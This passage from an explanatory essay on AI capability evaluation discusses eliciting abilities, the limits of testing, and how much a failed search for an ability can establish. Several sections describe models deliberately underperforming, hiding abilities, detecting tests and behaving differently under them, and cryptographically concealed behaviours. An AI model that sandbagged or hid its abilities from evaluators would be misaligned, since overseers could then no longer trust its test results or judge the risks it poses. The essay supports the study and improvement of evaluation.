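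Goemans and colleagues don't think evaluators can rely on such tasks for attacks unlike any known ones, since nobody can list those attacks in advance. They suggest watching for new attacks after release and having a plan for taking the model offline. They acknowledge that harm may come faster than anyone can respond, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. Those reasons could also lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly when they test it before release.

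### Deliberate underperformance

A model may score below its ability because someone trained it to, or because it has a reason of its own, such as avoiding restrictions. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called strategic underperformance hypothetical and thought it very unlikely that the leading models of the time were capable of it. By July 2026, the International Network was warning evaluators that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and that a model may have detected the test even if it doesn't mention it. This does not establish that models underperform on purpose, but testers can no longer take the 2024 assessment for granted.

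Even a small chance of concealment limits what we can conclude from a failed search. Suppose a model that has the ability has a 10 percent chance of concealing it, and the search finds a concealed ability one time in five and an unconcealed one every time. Then d, the probability that the search finds the ability if the model has it, is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 92 percent. A failed search lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 30 percent to about 3 percent. More searching of the same kind can't lower it further, because the search misses only concealed abilities.

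*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It proves that a model able to draw all the distinctions its evaluator draws can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. On this account, trying harder to elicit the ability doesn't help, but changing the evaluator can. The proof doesn't estimate how often real models do this, but it shows that conclusions based only on a model's behaviour depend on the assumption that the model cooperates.

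Fine-tuning weakens that assumption because it changes the weights directly. Goemans and colleagues think that a model could not resist it without a sudden and significant jump in capability, though they accept that fine-tuning may fail to bring out an ability for other reasons. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". Cryptographic constructions can hide a behaviour so well that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible search will find it.

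METR points out that most models are initially poorly prepared for long independent tasks, so a developer that wants a low score can get one by making little effort at elicitation, even if the model hides nothing. Keeping the test tasks secret doesn't prevent this, so outsiders need to do the elicitation themselves or check how much the developer did.

### Whether testers can ever say "cannot"

Sceptics conclude that no amount of testing justifies the claim that a model cannot do something. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound, not an upper one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests are generally insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Sceptics can also challenge the Bayesian calculation, because testers can measure d only for the kinds of hidden ability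 they know how to plant and have no sample of the kinds that every search has missed.

If "cannot" covers every procedure that anyone could ever invent, the sceptics are right. But decisions about a model rarely depend on a claim that broad. A developer may only need to know that no group with less than $5 million will get the model above 20 percent on certain tasks before next April. Human-bounding elicitation can provide evidence for this if the team doing it is stronger than any such group. The claim would need to be renewed after April, and it would be refuted if such a group succeeded in March.

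The elicitation effort required depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation for risks from unsophisticated attackers but want a much more thorough search for sophisticated ones, continuing until testers see no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. Developers do not always relate their elicitation effort to likely attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 50 percent on justifying its elicitation because the company listed suitable methods but did not explain why they would match what likely attackers could do.

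Evaluators may not know who the attackers are or what a state can do in secret, and for a model with public weights, the relevant period has no end. These are good objections to particular bounds, and where they apply, a developer should not rely on the model's inability as its reason for releasing it. A bound may still be possible for a model that stays on secure servers and faces attackers of a known kind.

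The acceptable remaining probability that a model has a dangerous ability depends on the harm it could cause. METR mentions 0.1 percent as a possible limit on the risk of catastrophe from a single increase in scale. If a model with the ability would cause a catastrophe one time in twenty, the probability that it has the ability must fall to 2 percent to meet that limit. If that probability was 30 percent before the search, the search must be able to find about 95 percent of existing abilities. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would have to run the search on about 60 models with hidden abilities and never miss one. If other evidence, such as an understanding of why the model fails, had lowered the starting probability to 5 percent, a search that finds 61 percent of abilities would be enough.
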